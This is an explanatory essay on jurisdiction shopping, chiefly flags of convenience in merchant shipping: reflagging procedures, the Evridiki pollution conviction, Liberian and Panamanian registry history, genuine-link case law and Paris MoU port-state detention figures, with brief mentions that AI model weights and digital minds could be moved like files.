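# Flags of convenience and jurisdiction shopping: choosing a regulator, from ships and companies to AI and digital minds

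## What it means to choose your regulator

Jurisdiction shopping is the practice of choosing which state's law applies to an activity by choosing where to register, incorporate, host or operate it. Shipowners do it most openly. Every merchant ship must have a nationality, and the law of the state that registers it, its flag state, applies on board on the high seas. Some states register ships that foreigners own. Their registers are called open registries, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". More than half of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity now sails under these flags. Companies similarly choose where to incorporate, and some website operators have tried to choose which law applies to them by choosing where to locate their servers.

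The tanker Acheloos shows that the country whose law governs a ship need not be the one that helps its crew. A Chinese yard delivered it in June 2026 to Dynacom, the tanker company of the Greek shipowner George Procopiou. It flies the Liberian flag, so Liberian law applies on board. On 20 July a projectile hit it off Oman. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Iran strikes again at Procopiou’s fleet* (2026), the ship was reportedly using a corridor close to the Omani coast that the United States facilitated after Iranian mines had made the usual lanes too dangerous. The crew were unhurt, and 14 Filipino seafarers among them flew home on 9 August with help from the Philippine government's Migrant Workers Office (Daily Tribune, *14 Filipino Seafarers Repatriated After Missile Incident in Oman*, 2026).

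The Cyprus Mail calls Dynacom the ship's manager, while The Maritime Executive's *Second Dynacom-Owned Tanker Reportedly Hit in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) calls it the owner. Both descriptions may be fair, since shipping groups commonly put each vessel into its own company.

### Making rules, judging, enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's authority into the powers to make rules, to judge cases and to enforce, meaning to arrest, seize, detain and shut down. A legislature can pass rules about conduct abroad, and many do. A court can often try someone for acts committed elsewhere if the defendant is present or has property in the country. Police and coast guards have much less power to act abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's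 territory unless some rule permits it, but left states considerable freedom to legislate and judge about events abroad.

Moving to another jurisdiction usually frees the mover from the old rules. It protects much less against enforcement, which depends on where people and objects physically are, because they tend to return to the old jurisdiction.

The owner and operator of a second Liberian-flagged tanker, the Evridiki, were both based in Athens, according to Baird Maritime's *Tanker owner, operator, chief engineer convicted in US for concealing deliberate pollution*. In March 2019 the ship brought crude oil to Delaware Bay, where the US Coast Guard boarded it. Tankers collect oily water in the bottom of the hull. They may pump it into the sea only if it contains less than 15 parts of oil per million, which a meter checks as the water leaves, and the engineers must log each discharge in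 an Oil Record Book. The Evridiki's meter read zero. An officer traced the sample line by hand and found a hidden valve behind the equipment. When he opened it, the reading jumped to 40 or more.

The limit on oil comes from MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Under MARPOL a flag state may prosecute a violation wherever it happens. A port state may prosecute a foreign ship only for violations in its own ports and waters, and can only pass evidence of anything further out to the flag state. Under these rules, only Liberia could prosecute an engineer for discharging oil on the high seas from a Liberian-flagged ship. The Coast Guard still held the ship and its whole crew. The chief engineer, Nikolaos Vastardis, and 32 other foreign seafarers spent most of a month in the country without any court process before they petitioned for release. A jury then convicted Vastardis on four counts,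 and the judge sentenced him to a $7,500 fine and three years' probation.

Vastardis argued on appeal that the United States had no authority over records he had falsified at sea. In *United States v. Nikolaos Vastardis* (2021), Judge Fuentes agreed that an American court could not convict him for crimes in international waters, but upheld the convictions because the inaccurate record book was aboard when the ship was in American waters. An earlier appeals court had ruled similarly. According to the marine insurer Steamship Mutual's summary of that ruling, the law of the flag covers ships on the high seas but does not displace the port state's power once a ship is in its internal waters.

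Because the Evridiki flew the Liberian flag, the United States could not punish the discharge itself. It could still enforce its rules for ships in port and detain the ship. If the Evridiki had never called at an American port, the United States could not have tried the engineer or held the ship. But a tanker is not much use to its owner unless it calls where the buyers are.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state serves people badly, they can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things through complaints, lobbying or votes, which he called voice. A shipowner who dislikes the crewing rules at home can use voice by petitioning the ministry, or exit by registering the next ship in Liberia.

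Hirschman also argued that exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers with the most to lose from a bad railway switched to the road, and they were also the ones who would have complained the most had they stayed. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway because it could draw on public money.

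A state that loses its best-informed firms loses the people who could have told it which rules do not work. It also loses a lobby for weaker rules, so those who remain may find it easier to pass strict ones. Hirschman's scheme does not predict which effect is larger, since that depends on who leaves. Even the possibility of leaving gives a firm influence, since one that could plausibly go will usually get a hearing without moving. This is one reason why counting departures understates the influence of havens, the states that attract outsiders with lighter, faster or cheaper rules.

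He also noticed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who take a child out of a poor public school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a shipowner who changes flags to escape a pollution rule still sails the same sea.

### Shopping, evasion and impatience

Jurisdiction shopping and evasion can both leave a rule without effect. A useful test for telling them apart is whether the arrangement would still work if every authority involved knew all the facts. The Evridiki's registration passes, because its Liberian flag was public and the American prosecutors never claimed that the owner had done wrong by choosing it. The hidden valve fails, and so does the conduct described at the companies' sentencing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Tanker Owner and Operator Sentenced for Obstructing Justice* reports that senior employees ashore had e-mailed forged certificates and fake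 seals to the ship. One certificate recorded a calibration of the oil meter on a day when the meter had no power. The judge fined the two companies $3 million in total.

A different flag would not have made the dumping lawful, at least among the many states that have joined MARPOL, including Liberia. The flag determined which state could prosecute, but the limit on oil discharges was the same.

The U.S. Department of Justice describes a very similar case aboard the Good Heart, a Liberian-flagged bulk carrier whose Greek chief engineer pleaded guilty to leaving discharges out of the record book. Fleeing from enforcement is also evasion, whatever flag the ship flies. Traders Union's *U.S. Justice Department secures guilty plea in shadow tanker evasion case* reports that the former master of the tanker Bella 1, which was carrying 1.8 million barrels of Iranian oil, defied a Coast Guard cutter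 in December 2025, and that the ship stayed ahead of the Americans for weeks.

A fair number of attempts to choose a regulator fail, sometimes without anyone lying, because the home state declines to give the move its intended effect. British tax law, for example, has long treated a company as resident where its central management and control sit, so a company incorporated abroad may still be resident in Britain if its directors run it from London. Most of the later cases depend on recognition, the acceptance by other states of a legal status that one state has granted.

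Firms' motives also matter, and calling havens "lax" can obscure them. Some firms leave because a strict regulator has made a decision they dislike, while others leave because a slow regulator cannot decide in time, though it may well say yes in the end. The two kinds of departure look identical in the statistics but call for different responses. A state must soften a strict rule or find a way to apply it abroad to keep the first group, but hiring more examiners may be enough to keep the second.

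After Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, many new medicines reached British patients well before American ones, a gap critics called the drug lag. The tougher standard of proof and the slow handling of applications both contributed, but how much each mattered was long disputed. In 1992 Congress addressed the slowness by charging applicants fees that paid for additional reviewers, and the Food and Drug Administration committed itself to target dates. Review times fell, though Congress had not changed the standard of proof.

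### What can move

A firm that "moves" seldom moves all its parts together. Its legal seat is where it is registered or incorporated, and changing that may take little more than forms and fees. Its physical assets are its ships, buildings and machines. Its people are its owners, managers and staff, whose families and nationalities can limit where they move. Its customers usually do not move at all.

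Each part of an enterprise gives a state a different kind of power over it. The legal seat largely determines whose rules govern the enterprise's own affairs. Assets and people can be physically seized or detained by officers of the state they are in. A state where the enterprise has only customers can still impose a market-access rule, which binds anyone who wants to sell to them. The Evridiki had its legal seat in Liberia and its managers in Athens, but on the day in question the hull, the crew and the cargo's destination were all in Delaware Bay.

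The cases below differ in what moves. A shipowner changes the ship's legal seat, while the ship itself goes wherever the cargo is. A company that reincorporates in Delaware typically moves only its legal seat. Offshore hosting moves the machines, while the operators and most of the customers stay in their home countries. With AI, some physical parts are easier to move than others. Data centres are heavy and need a lot of electricity, but a trained model's weights, the stored numbers that make it up, are a file that someone can copy.

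In the last case, the people are digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, whether advanced AIs or emulated human brains. Whether any existing system qualifies is disputed. If such minds existed, moving the person would mean moving a file, and we would have to reconsider the assumption that people are the hardest part to relocate.

### When moving pays

A small calculation brings out what the choice depends on. Suppose that a move to a haven saves a firm 3 million a year for ten years and costs 5 million once. Suppose also that, with probability p, other states respond by shutting the firm out of a market worth 4 million a year to it. Over the ten years the firm saves 30 million, pays 5 million and expects to lose 40 million times p. The move pays if

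30 − 5 − 40p > 0,

which is to say if p is below 0.625. The sum ignores interest and treats the firm as indifferent to risk, and both simplifications flatter the move a little, since the cost comes first and many firms do mind a gamble.

If the other states become somewhat less tolerant and p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected gain of 5 million becomes an expected loss of 3 million, even though the haven's law has not changed. To restore the firm's expected gain, the haven would have to improve its offer by 800,000 a year. It could instead pay the whole cost of the move, but this would only raise the break-even value of p from 0.625 to 0.75. The haven has little control over whether other states refuse, which matters as much as its own offer.

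The size of the market matters too. If the market at risk were worth only 2 million a year, the firm would lose at most 20 million against a net saving of 25 million, and would leave even if exclusion were certain. In this example, the threat of closing the market can deter the firm only if the market is worth more than 2.5 million a year. A large economy may meet that threshold alone, but a small one probably has to act with others. Delay also weakens the threat. If exclusion comes only after five years, the firm again loses at most 20 million and the move pays at any value of p, so taking that long to decide whether to recognise a foreign arrangement has the same effect on this firm's decision as accepting it.

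The same calculation shows how a strict regulator differs from a slow one. A strict rule costs the firm 3 million every year it stays. A slow regulator costs it 3 million a year only until the decision comes, so if that takes two years, leaving saves 6 million rather than 30 million. The move then pays only if p is below 0.025, so a firm that believes the two-year date will nearly always wait. A slow regulator that gives no believable date loses firms it would have approved.

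## How ships take a foreign flag

Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork, because nationality is a legal status that any state can grant. Ships need a nationality because, under Article 89 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), no state may claim any part of the high seas as territory. Without some further rule, a killing or a collision there would happen under no country's law. The flag state's authority fills that gap. The Oxford University Press chapter *Flag States* (2015) describes that authority as one of the principal ways of keeping legal order at sea, though less important since coastal states extended their own authority further from shore.

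A ship without a nationality is almost unusable. No government will defend its interests abroad, any state's warship may board it, and a bank that wants to lend against it has no register in which to record the mortgage. Any state may grant ships its nationality, even if it has no coast. Mongolia and Luxembourg, both landlocked, run ship registers.

### Articles 91, 92 and 94

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (reprinted by IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute) lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. The United States can require American owners, while Liberia can accept a company with a Liberian address, and both registrations are valid. The article also calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, but it does not define the term, and the requirement has not stopped open registries from growing.

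Article 92 limits a ship to one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive authority over it on the high seas, except where treaties provide otherwise. A ship may not change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes. A ship that sails under two flags, using whichever is convenient, can claim neither nationality, and other states may treat it as stateless.

In return, according to the Centre for International Law's *1982 UNCLOS Excerpts* (2015), Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships and "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over them. A qualified surveyor must inspect each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. The officers must be suitably qualified, and the crew must be large enough for the ship. After a serious accident on the high seas, the flag state must hold an inquiry. In all this it must follow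 generally accepted international rules, which in practice means treaties such as MARPOL.

Those duties limit what a register can offer shipowners. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have all joined the main safety and pollution treaties, so a ship that moves to one of them still needs the same lifeboats and must still meet the limit on oily water that bound the Evridiki. The owner gets a different tax bill, a free choice of crew, faster paperwork and a different authority to check compliance. If that authority checks badly, Article 94 only lets other states report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and act "if appropriate". They cannot take the flag away.

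### Changing flags, step by step

A Greek owner might want to move a ten-year-old bulk carrier from the Greek register to Liberia's because of slow paperwork, crewing rules, payments to the seafarers' insurance fund or a shortage of crew. Newmoney's *Στη 10η θέση παγκοσμίως η ελληνική σημαία* (2026), a Greek business report, lists these as long-standing complaints.

The owner usually begins by forming a company that will own only this ship. The Liberian flag is for Liberian owners, but a Liberian company counts as one regardless of who holds its shares, and the firm that runs the ship register also registers companies. A foreign company can also qualify by enrolling with the register as a foreign maritime entity. Owners often have other reasons to want a one-ship company. If the ship does more damage than its insurance covers, claimants can normally reach only that company's assets, which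 by then may be just the wrecked ship. The group can also sell the ship by selling the company's shares.

Next the Greek register has to remove the ship. If a bank holds a mortgage on it, the bank must agree, because removal would erase the record of its security. Once the owner has settled what is due, the register issues a deletion certificate, which confirms that the ship is no longer registered there. The home state has some power to block the exit at this point. An American owner, for example, needs approval from the U.S. Maritime Administration before moving an American-flagged ship to a foreign register.

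Under the one-flag rule, Liberia will not want to register a ship that is still Greek, but the bank will not give up its Greek mortgage until it has a Liberian one. Lawyers solve this by holding a call with the bank and both registers, during which the Greek officials delete the ship and the Liberian registrar enters it, with the new mortgage, a few minutes later. The Liberian register commonly issues a provisional certificate first and a permanent one when the last documents arrive.

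A classification society carries out the survey that Article 94 calls for. Classification societies are private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian society DNV, that write technical rules for hulls and engines and employ surveyors to check ships against them. Flag states may delegate treaty inspections to them, and the open registries delegate most of theirs. The ship's safety certificates lapse when it leaves the Greek flag, so the society's surveyor boards it at a convenient port and issues new ones in Liberia's name. This can be quick if the ship stays with the same society and its earlier surveys are in order.

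The owner chooses and pays the classification society, which is a weakness. Some owners used to respond to a harsh survey by switching to another society, which the trade calls class hopping. In 2009 the International Association of Classification Societies adopted a common agreement on transfers to discourage this.

The fees are small by the standards of shipping. A register typically charges a one-time registration fee and then a yearly tonnage tax based on the ship's size rather than its profits. At 20 cents a ton, for example, the owner of a ship measuring 50,000 tons would pay $10,000 a year. Liberia does not tax what ships on its register earn abroad.

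Crewing rules matter far more. Every flag state issues a document setting the smallest crew a ship may sail with. Liberia specifies numbers and ranks but no nationality, and it endorses officers' foreign licences so that, for example, an engineer qualified in the Philippines can serve aboard. On an American-flagged ship, the officers and at least three quarters of the other seafarers must be US citizens. After the move, the Greek owner may keep the present crew or replace them with people from anywhere.

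Finally, the ship gets a new radio call sign and someone paints "Monrovia" on its stern, though it never has to visit Liberia. For life, it keeps the same seven-digit identification number from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

A ship can also take a foreign flag temporarily. In a bareboat charter, the owner leases out the ship without a crew, and the charterer runs it as if it were its own. Some states let the charterer register the ship under their flag for the length of the lease. The original register suspends its own flag, so the ship flies only one at a time, but it keeps the record of ownership and mortgages, so the lender's security stays there.

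### What the owner saves

The best-known measurements come from the United States, where the government pays some owners to stay under the American flag and so has a reason to measure what the flag costs. A comparison published by the U.S. Maritime Administration in 2011 put the running costs of an American-flagged ship in foreign trade at about $20,000 a day in 2010, against about $7,500 for a foreign-flagged one. Crew accounted for roughly $13,700 a day on the American-flagged ship and $2,600 on the foreign-flagged one. The gap in running costs comes to about $4.6 million a year, nearly nine tenths of it for crew. By 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was reporting a gap of more than $6 million a year. In 1999 the American container line SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags and saved up to $3.5 million a year on each.

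An owner in Greece or Denmark would save less by changing flag than an American owner, because American wages and crewing rules are unusual. The carriers that supplied the American cost figures also stood to gain from a larger subsidy, though this could hardly account for a crew bill five times as high. Registration fees are so small beside these savings that a register that halved them would give an owner little extra reason to join.

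Besides wages, the choice of flag depends on lenders' preferences, access to cargo, sanctions and the wishes of the owner's government. *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the share of each country's fleet, by carrying capacity, that flew a foreign flag on 1 January 2025. The share was 88% for Greece, 89% for Germany and 84% for Japan, as one would expect of countries with expensive crews, but it was also 61% for China, whose seafarers are much cheaper. Iranian owners kept 98% of their capacity under their national flag, and Saudi owners 93%.

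### Panama, Liberia and two firms in Virginia

The modern practice began with American owners. The Seamen's Act of 1915 regulated hours, pay and food on American ships, set lifeboat standards and required officers and crew to share a language. Foreign competitors did not have to comply. In August 1919 the Belen Quezada became the first foreign ship to move to Panama's register, and it later smuggled alcohol between Canada and the United States during Prohibition. In 1922 the owners of two American liners, the Reliance and the Resolute, moved them to Panama so that they could keep serving alcohol to passengers. Other owners switched to save on wages, since they could pay crews on early Panamanian-flagged ships at the much lower Japanese rates. A Panamanian law of 1925 gave the open register a firmer legal basis.

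The US government sometimes approved transfers to foreign flags. Early in the Second World War, it let American ships move to Panama's registry so that they could supply Britain without endangering American neutrality.

By the late 1940s Panama had become less attractive to shipowners. American unions and European shipowners were hostile to its register, its politics were unsettled, and its fees and regulations were increasing. In 1948 the company of Edward Stettinius, Franklin Roosevelt's last Secretary of State, set up a rival register in Liberia in partnership with the government. The company kept 65% of the revenue, while 25% went to the Liberian state and 10% to social programmes. Liberia filled the gaps in its own code with American maritime case law, which owners and their New York bankers were largely familiar with. The Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos registered the first vessel,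 the World Peace, on 11 March 1949. Stettinius died that year and the business passed to the International Bank of Washington, but the register kept growing, and by the end of the 1960s it had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world.

Liberia's register survived the civil war that began in 1989 because its staff and files were in the United States. At one stage its fees supplied about 70% of the government's revenue, partly because the rest of the tax base had collapsed. In 1990 the firm that ran the register, by then called International Registries, began to run a second one for the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of a few dozen atolls and islands. It later fell out with Charles Taylor, the warlord who had become Liberia's president, over how much money he wanted. Taylor gave the contract to a new American firm, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR). International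 Registries then concentrated on the Marshall Islands register, bringing its expertise and its contacts among shipowners.

Liberia earns income from its ship register, although it does not run the register itself. A UN panel of experts reported in 2001 that this income had helped to pay for arms deliveries in breach of a Security Council embargo.

Both firms still have their headquarters in northern Virginia. LISCR runs the Liberian register under the supervision of the Liberia Maritime Authority, according to the Italian trade site Blueconomy's *La Liberia conquista i mari* (2026). Panama runs its register through its own maritime authority and consulates. Contracting out the register brings Liberia and the Marshall Islands revenue without requiring local shipowners, large ports or many trained surveyors. The state provides its sovereign authority, and the contractor finds the customers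 and does most of the work in return for a share of the fees.

It is less clear whether the contractor has good reason to be careful. It earns more when more ships join, which encourages leniency, but a register whose ships keep failing inspections in port will lose the owners it most wants. *Big Three* (2026), an article in The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine friendly to the industry, describes the leading registers as round-the-clock services that compete on compliance and predictable prices. That may be true of the largest registers, which have a reputation to protect, but not of a small new one.

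### Second registers

High-cost countries could not easily stop shipowners from moving their ships to foreign flags. During the 1980s several of them set up a second register, which used the national flag or that of a dependency but had looser rules on crew. The Isle of Man served this purpose for Britain from 1984. Norway created the Norwegian International Ship Register in 1987, after much of its fleet had left the Norwegian flag in the preceding years. Denmark followed in 1988 and Germany in 1989.

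Norway's new register let shipowners negotiate a foreign sailor's wages with a union from the sailor's own country, whereas wages on the ordinary register followed Norwegian agreements. A Filipino deckhand on a Norwegian ship could therefore earn a rate agreed in Manila. To give its own workers some protection, Norway normally required a Norwegian master and barred the ships from carrying cargo between Norwegian ports, where they would have undercut local crews.

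Denmark let its unions bargain only for seafarers living in Denmark, or those with equivalent rights, while foreign unions bargained for the others. Two people could therefore do the same job on the same ship for very different wages. Danish unions complained to the International Labour Organization, whose committee on freedom of association agreed that a union should be free to represent all its members. Denmark also exempted its resident seafarers' wages on these ships from income tax, which let owners pay them less without reducing their take-home pay, so the state bore part of the cost of keeping Danes employed.

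A German law let shipowners hire foreign seafarers on terms below the German ones. After the shipping company Sloman Neptun hired Filipino seafarers this way, a seafarers' committee argued that the law amounted to an illegal subsidy, and the case reached the European Court of Justice. The court rejected the argument in 1993 because the advantage to the owner did not come out of state funds.

Second registers worked better in some countries than in others. In January 2025, according to UNCTAD, Danish owners had half of their capacity under foreign flags, Norwegian owners 68% and German owners 89%. The Danish and Norwegian international registers together held about 44 million deadweight tons (the weight ships can carry), roughly a tenth of Liberia's total. Second registers probably kept some ships and officers' jobs at home, but cheaper crews alone did not bring German owners back. UNCTAD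 noted in 2025 that the United States was reportedly considering an international register in the U.S. Virgin Islands.

### Who holds the tonnage now

At the start of 2026 the world fleet had 115,655 ships with a capacity of 2.53 billion deadweight tons, according to Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026). About 71% of that capacity flew the flag of a country other than the owner's, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ναυτιλία* (2026), a Greek summary of UNCTAD's latest figures. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together held 44.1% of world capacity, down from 45.1% a year earlier. Liberia had 5,846 ships and 17.7% of capacity, according to the Cyprus Mail's *What the world’s biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026).

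UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) ranks Panama second, as does the table below for 1 January. By September, the Marshall Islands had overtaken Panama, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026), which relies on the shipping data firm Clarksons. The table's last column is in gross tons, which measure a ship's internal volume, so it cannot be compared directly with the other two.

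| Flag | 1 January 2025 (million deadweight tons) | 1 January 2026 (million deadweight tons) | 1 September 2026 (million gross tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 424 | 447 | 317 |
| Panama | 371 | 350 | 196 |
| Marshall Islands | 305 | 318 | 213 |

Panama's fleet shrank by 15% in the first eight months of 2026. It still had more ships than Liberia, 7,516 to 6,167, but they were smaller and older on average. Blueconomy gives two reasons for the losses. Under international pressure, Panama had moved towards stricter checks on old ships and on tankers carrying oil from countries under sanctions. It had also quarrelled with China over who should run the port terminals on the canal, and some owners considered leaving because they borrow from Chinese banks or need Chinese ports. The available figures do not separate the two effects. Losing suspect tankers may improve a register's reputation,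 but owners who leave because of their lenders probably have no complaint about Panama's rules.

Many of the departing ships moved to the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Since 2024, 673 ships with a combined capacity of more than 52 million tons have also moved to Singapore's register from other flags, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

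## How ports, insurers and navies limit what a flag can do

Governments that disliked open registries first tried to deny that the registries' flags counted, arguing that Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and state. They mostly lost. Inspecting ships in port, whatever their flag, was much more effective.

### The genuine link

In 1956 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, proposed making a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state a condition for other states to recognise the ship's nationality. Governments left this condition out of the Geneva Convention on the High Seas of 1958, according to *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar 2026), a speech by the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. They kept the phrase, but attached to it only a duty on the flag state to control its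 ships effectively.

The International Court of Justice considered flags of convenience in a dispute over committee seats. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, later the International Maritime Organization (IMO), had a safety committee with 14 members, of which at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In January 1959 Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the assembly voted both down and elected the countries ranked ninth and tenth. The British delegate argued that the ships had to really belong to the country. Norway suggested subtracting foreign-owned ships from each country's tonnage and adding ships that its nationals kept under other flags.

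In its 1960 advisory opinion *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that only registered tonnage mattered in identifying the largest ship-owning nations for seats on the committee. The judges reasoned that the nationality of shareholders would be hard to establish, that the organisation already used registered tonnage to share out its costs, and that the committee needed the cooperation of the states with authority over most of the world's ships. Because these reasons settled the question, the judges called the genuine link between a ship and its flag state irrelevant, and did not decide whether a state could ever disregard a flag for lack of one.

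The tribunal that Heidar now leads took up that question in the case of the Saiga, a tanker from St Vincent and the Grenadines that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. On 28 October 1997 a Guinean patrol boat fired on it and took it to Conakry, where a court convicted the master of smuggling and tax evasion. When St Vincent sued, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality. The provisional registration certificate had expired six weeks before the arrest, and Guinea saw no genuine link between the ship and St Vincent.

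The tribunal rejected both arguments. According to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999), it held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. It also treated the ship, its cargo and everyone aboard as a unit, so St Vincent could claim for injured people who were not its nationals. One judge, in a separate opinion summarised by ITLOS (1999), criticised the lax administration of St Vincent's register. Treves, who also sat on the tribunal, noted that nearly all the tribunal's early cases concerned ships that had changed flags and had only modest ties to the new one.

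The tribunal confirmed this reading in 2014, in a case about the Panamanian tanker Virginia G. Critics say the reading shelters flags of convenience. Heidar answers that in both cases the tribunal decided only that a state may not refuse to recognise a flag on its own judgment. The tribunal has never had to rule on what follows when a flag state proves unable or unwilling to control its ships.

Supporters of the genuine link also tried to define it by treaty. The UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986) would have made flag states require some national ownership or some national crew. To take effect, it needs 40 parties with at least a quarter of world tonnage, according to UNCTAD, and TradeWinds counted only 15. Much of the world's tonnage was in registers whose business the treaty threatened, and most traditional maritime states also stayed out.

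### Inspection in port

In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering off Brittany, ran onto rocks and spilled about 220,000 tons of crude oil. Several European maritime authorities had recently agreed to check working conditions on ships that visited their ports. After the wreck the public pressed hard for checks on safety and pollution equipment as well, and in 1982 fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control.

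Port state control does not depend on a ship's nationality, because a ship in port is inside the territory of the state inspecting it. An inspector starts with the certificates, the crew's qualifications and a walk around the ship, and inspects in more detail if there are clear grounds for suspicion. The inspector can order repairs by a certain date and can detain a ship that is too dangerous to sail. Under a rule known as "no more favourable treatment", inspectors hold ships to the main treaties even if their flag state never joined them, so an owner cannot avoid MARPOL's standards in these ports by choosing a flag state outside the treaty.

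The owner of a detained ship pays for the repairs and loses the ship's earnings until it is released. If the 50,000-ton ship that paid $10,000 a year in tonnage tax earns $15,000 a day, a week's detention costs its owner $105,000 in lost earnings, more than ten years of the tax.

According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained the ship in 688 of them (4.18%). The detention rate has been well above its pre-pandemic level for several years, and the organisation found no single type of fault that explained the rise. Members can also ban a ship from all their ports if inspectors detain it repeatedly or if it fails to go to the agreed repair yard. They issued 19 bans in 2025. Under the Tokyo MoU, a sister agreement for Asia and the Pacific, inspectors carried out 35,546 inspections that year, according to *Tokyo MoU releases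 their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

A port has only limited authority over what a ship did elsewhere. Italy had the Panamanian tanker Norstar arrested in a Spanish port for selling fuel to yachts on the high seas. The tribunal held in 2019 that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal and customs law to a lawful activity on the high seas, even though the arrest took place in port. The American case against the Evridiki's engineer did not raise this problem because it concerned a false record that was on board in American waters.

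### How the lists work

Every year the Paris organisation places flags on a white, grey or black list according to their ships' detentions over the previous three years. It treats 7% as the allowable detention rate, p, and then makes an allowance for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

and on the white list if they fall below

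Np − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)).

Flags in between are grey. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence.

Liberian-flagged ships had 6,319 inspections in 2023–2025. A 7% detention rate would have meant about 442 detentions, and the formula sets limits of 408 and 476 around that number. Liberia had 276, below the lower limit, so it is on the white list. Panama had 338 detentions and would have moved to the grey list at 369.

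A flag can be on the white list and still be worse than average, because the 7% yardstick is much higher than the actual average. According to Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained*, 40 of the 69 listed flags are white and only ten are black. The formula also favours large registers, because a good result from few inspections could more easily be luck. Lithuania is grey with a detention rate of 2.8% over only 107 inspections, while Panama is white with 5.9%.

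The lists affect a flag's customers because they count toward each ship's risk profile. A low-risk ship can typically expect a routine inspection every two to three years, and a high-risk one about every six months. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid poorly ranked flags, and flag states have a reason to check their own ships. When the Faroe Islands fell from 30th to 37th place after eight detentions in 225 inspections, the Faroese Maritime Authority increased its own inspections, according to its *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU White list* (2026).

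### Surveyors, insurers and crew contracts

Inspectors also record whether a classification society should have caught the fault that led to a detention. The Paris MoU reports such detentions in 0.1% of 2025 inspections of ships certified by DNV, and in 11.6% for a group of very small societies listed as "other". A society's rating also counts towards the ship's risk profile, so an owner who switches to a lenient society will probably face more port inspections.

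An owner also needs insurance against claims for pollution, injury and wrecks, and most owners get it from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. Twelve of these clubs share their largest claims and together cover roughly nine tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs' rules require a ship to keep its class with an approved society and to hold valid certificates from its flag state. Under the international convention on liability for oil spills, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have a certificate of insurance, and member states must not let it trade at their ports without one. A ship that loses its class is therefore likely to lose its insurance, and then much of its trade.

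The clubs also inform owners about enforcement. Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026) directs members to the new lists and to the faults inspectors found most often.

The Maritime Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006, extended port inspections to crews' working and living conditions. It requires written contracts, wages paid at least monthly, minimum rest, decent food and a paid journey home. Since 2017 owners have also had to carry insurance that covers abandoned crews, including up to four months of unpaid wages. Liberia was the first state to ratify it, and the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama were also among the first five. The convention regulated conditions on ships but, unlike the 1986 registration treaty, left registers free to accept foreign owners.

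Labour problems made up about a fifth of the faults that Paris MoU inspectors recorded in 2025. In a campaign on wages and contracts in late 2024, they detained only 30 of 3,863 ships for such faults. This may mean that most crews are properly paid, but inspectors rely largely on documents, which are easier to falsify than the physical condition of a ship.

### Are open registries substandard?

The International Chamber of Shipping and the International Transport Workers' Federation give opposite answers. The Chamber is the global association of shipowners, many of whom chose these flags. The Federation represents unions, some of whose members lost their jobs when ships left the national flag. The Federation has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948, and owners who sign its wage agreements also pay into its welfare fund.

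The Chamber's latest table scores flags on 19 criteria. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each have at most one negative mark, as do China, Greece and Japan. Several criteria only record whether the flag is on a white list. Others only record whether the state has ratified a treaty, which is weaker evidence of good ships than inspection results.

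The Paris figures allow a closer look. The rates below cover 2023–2025 and come from dividing detentions by inspections.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
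| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
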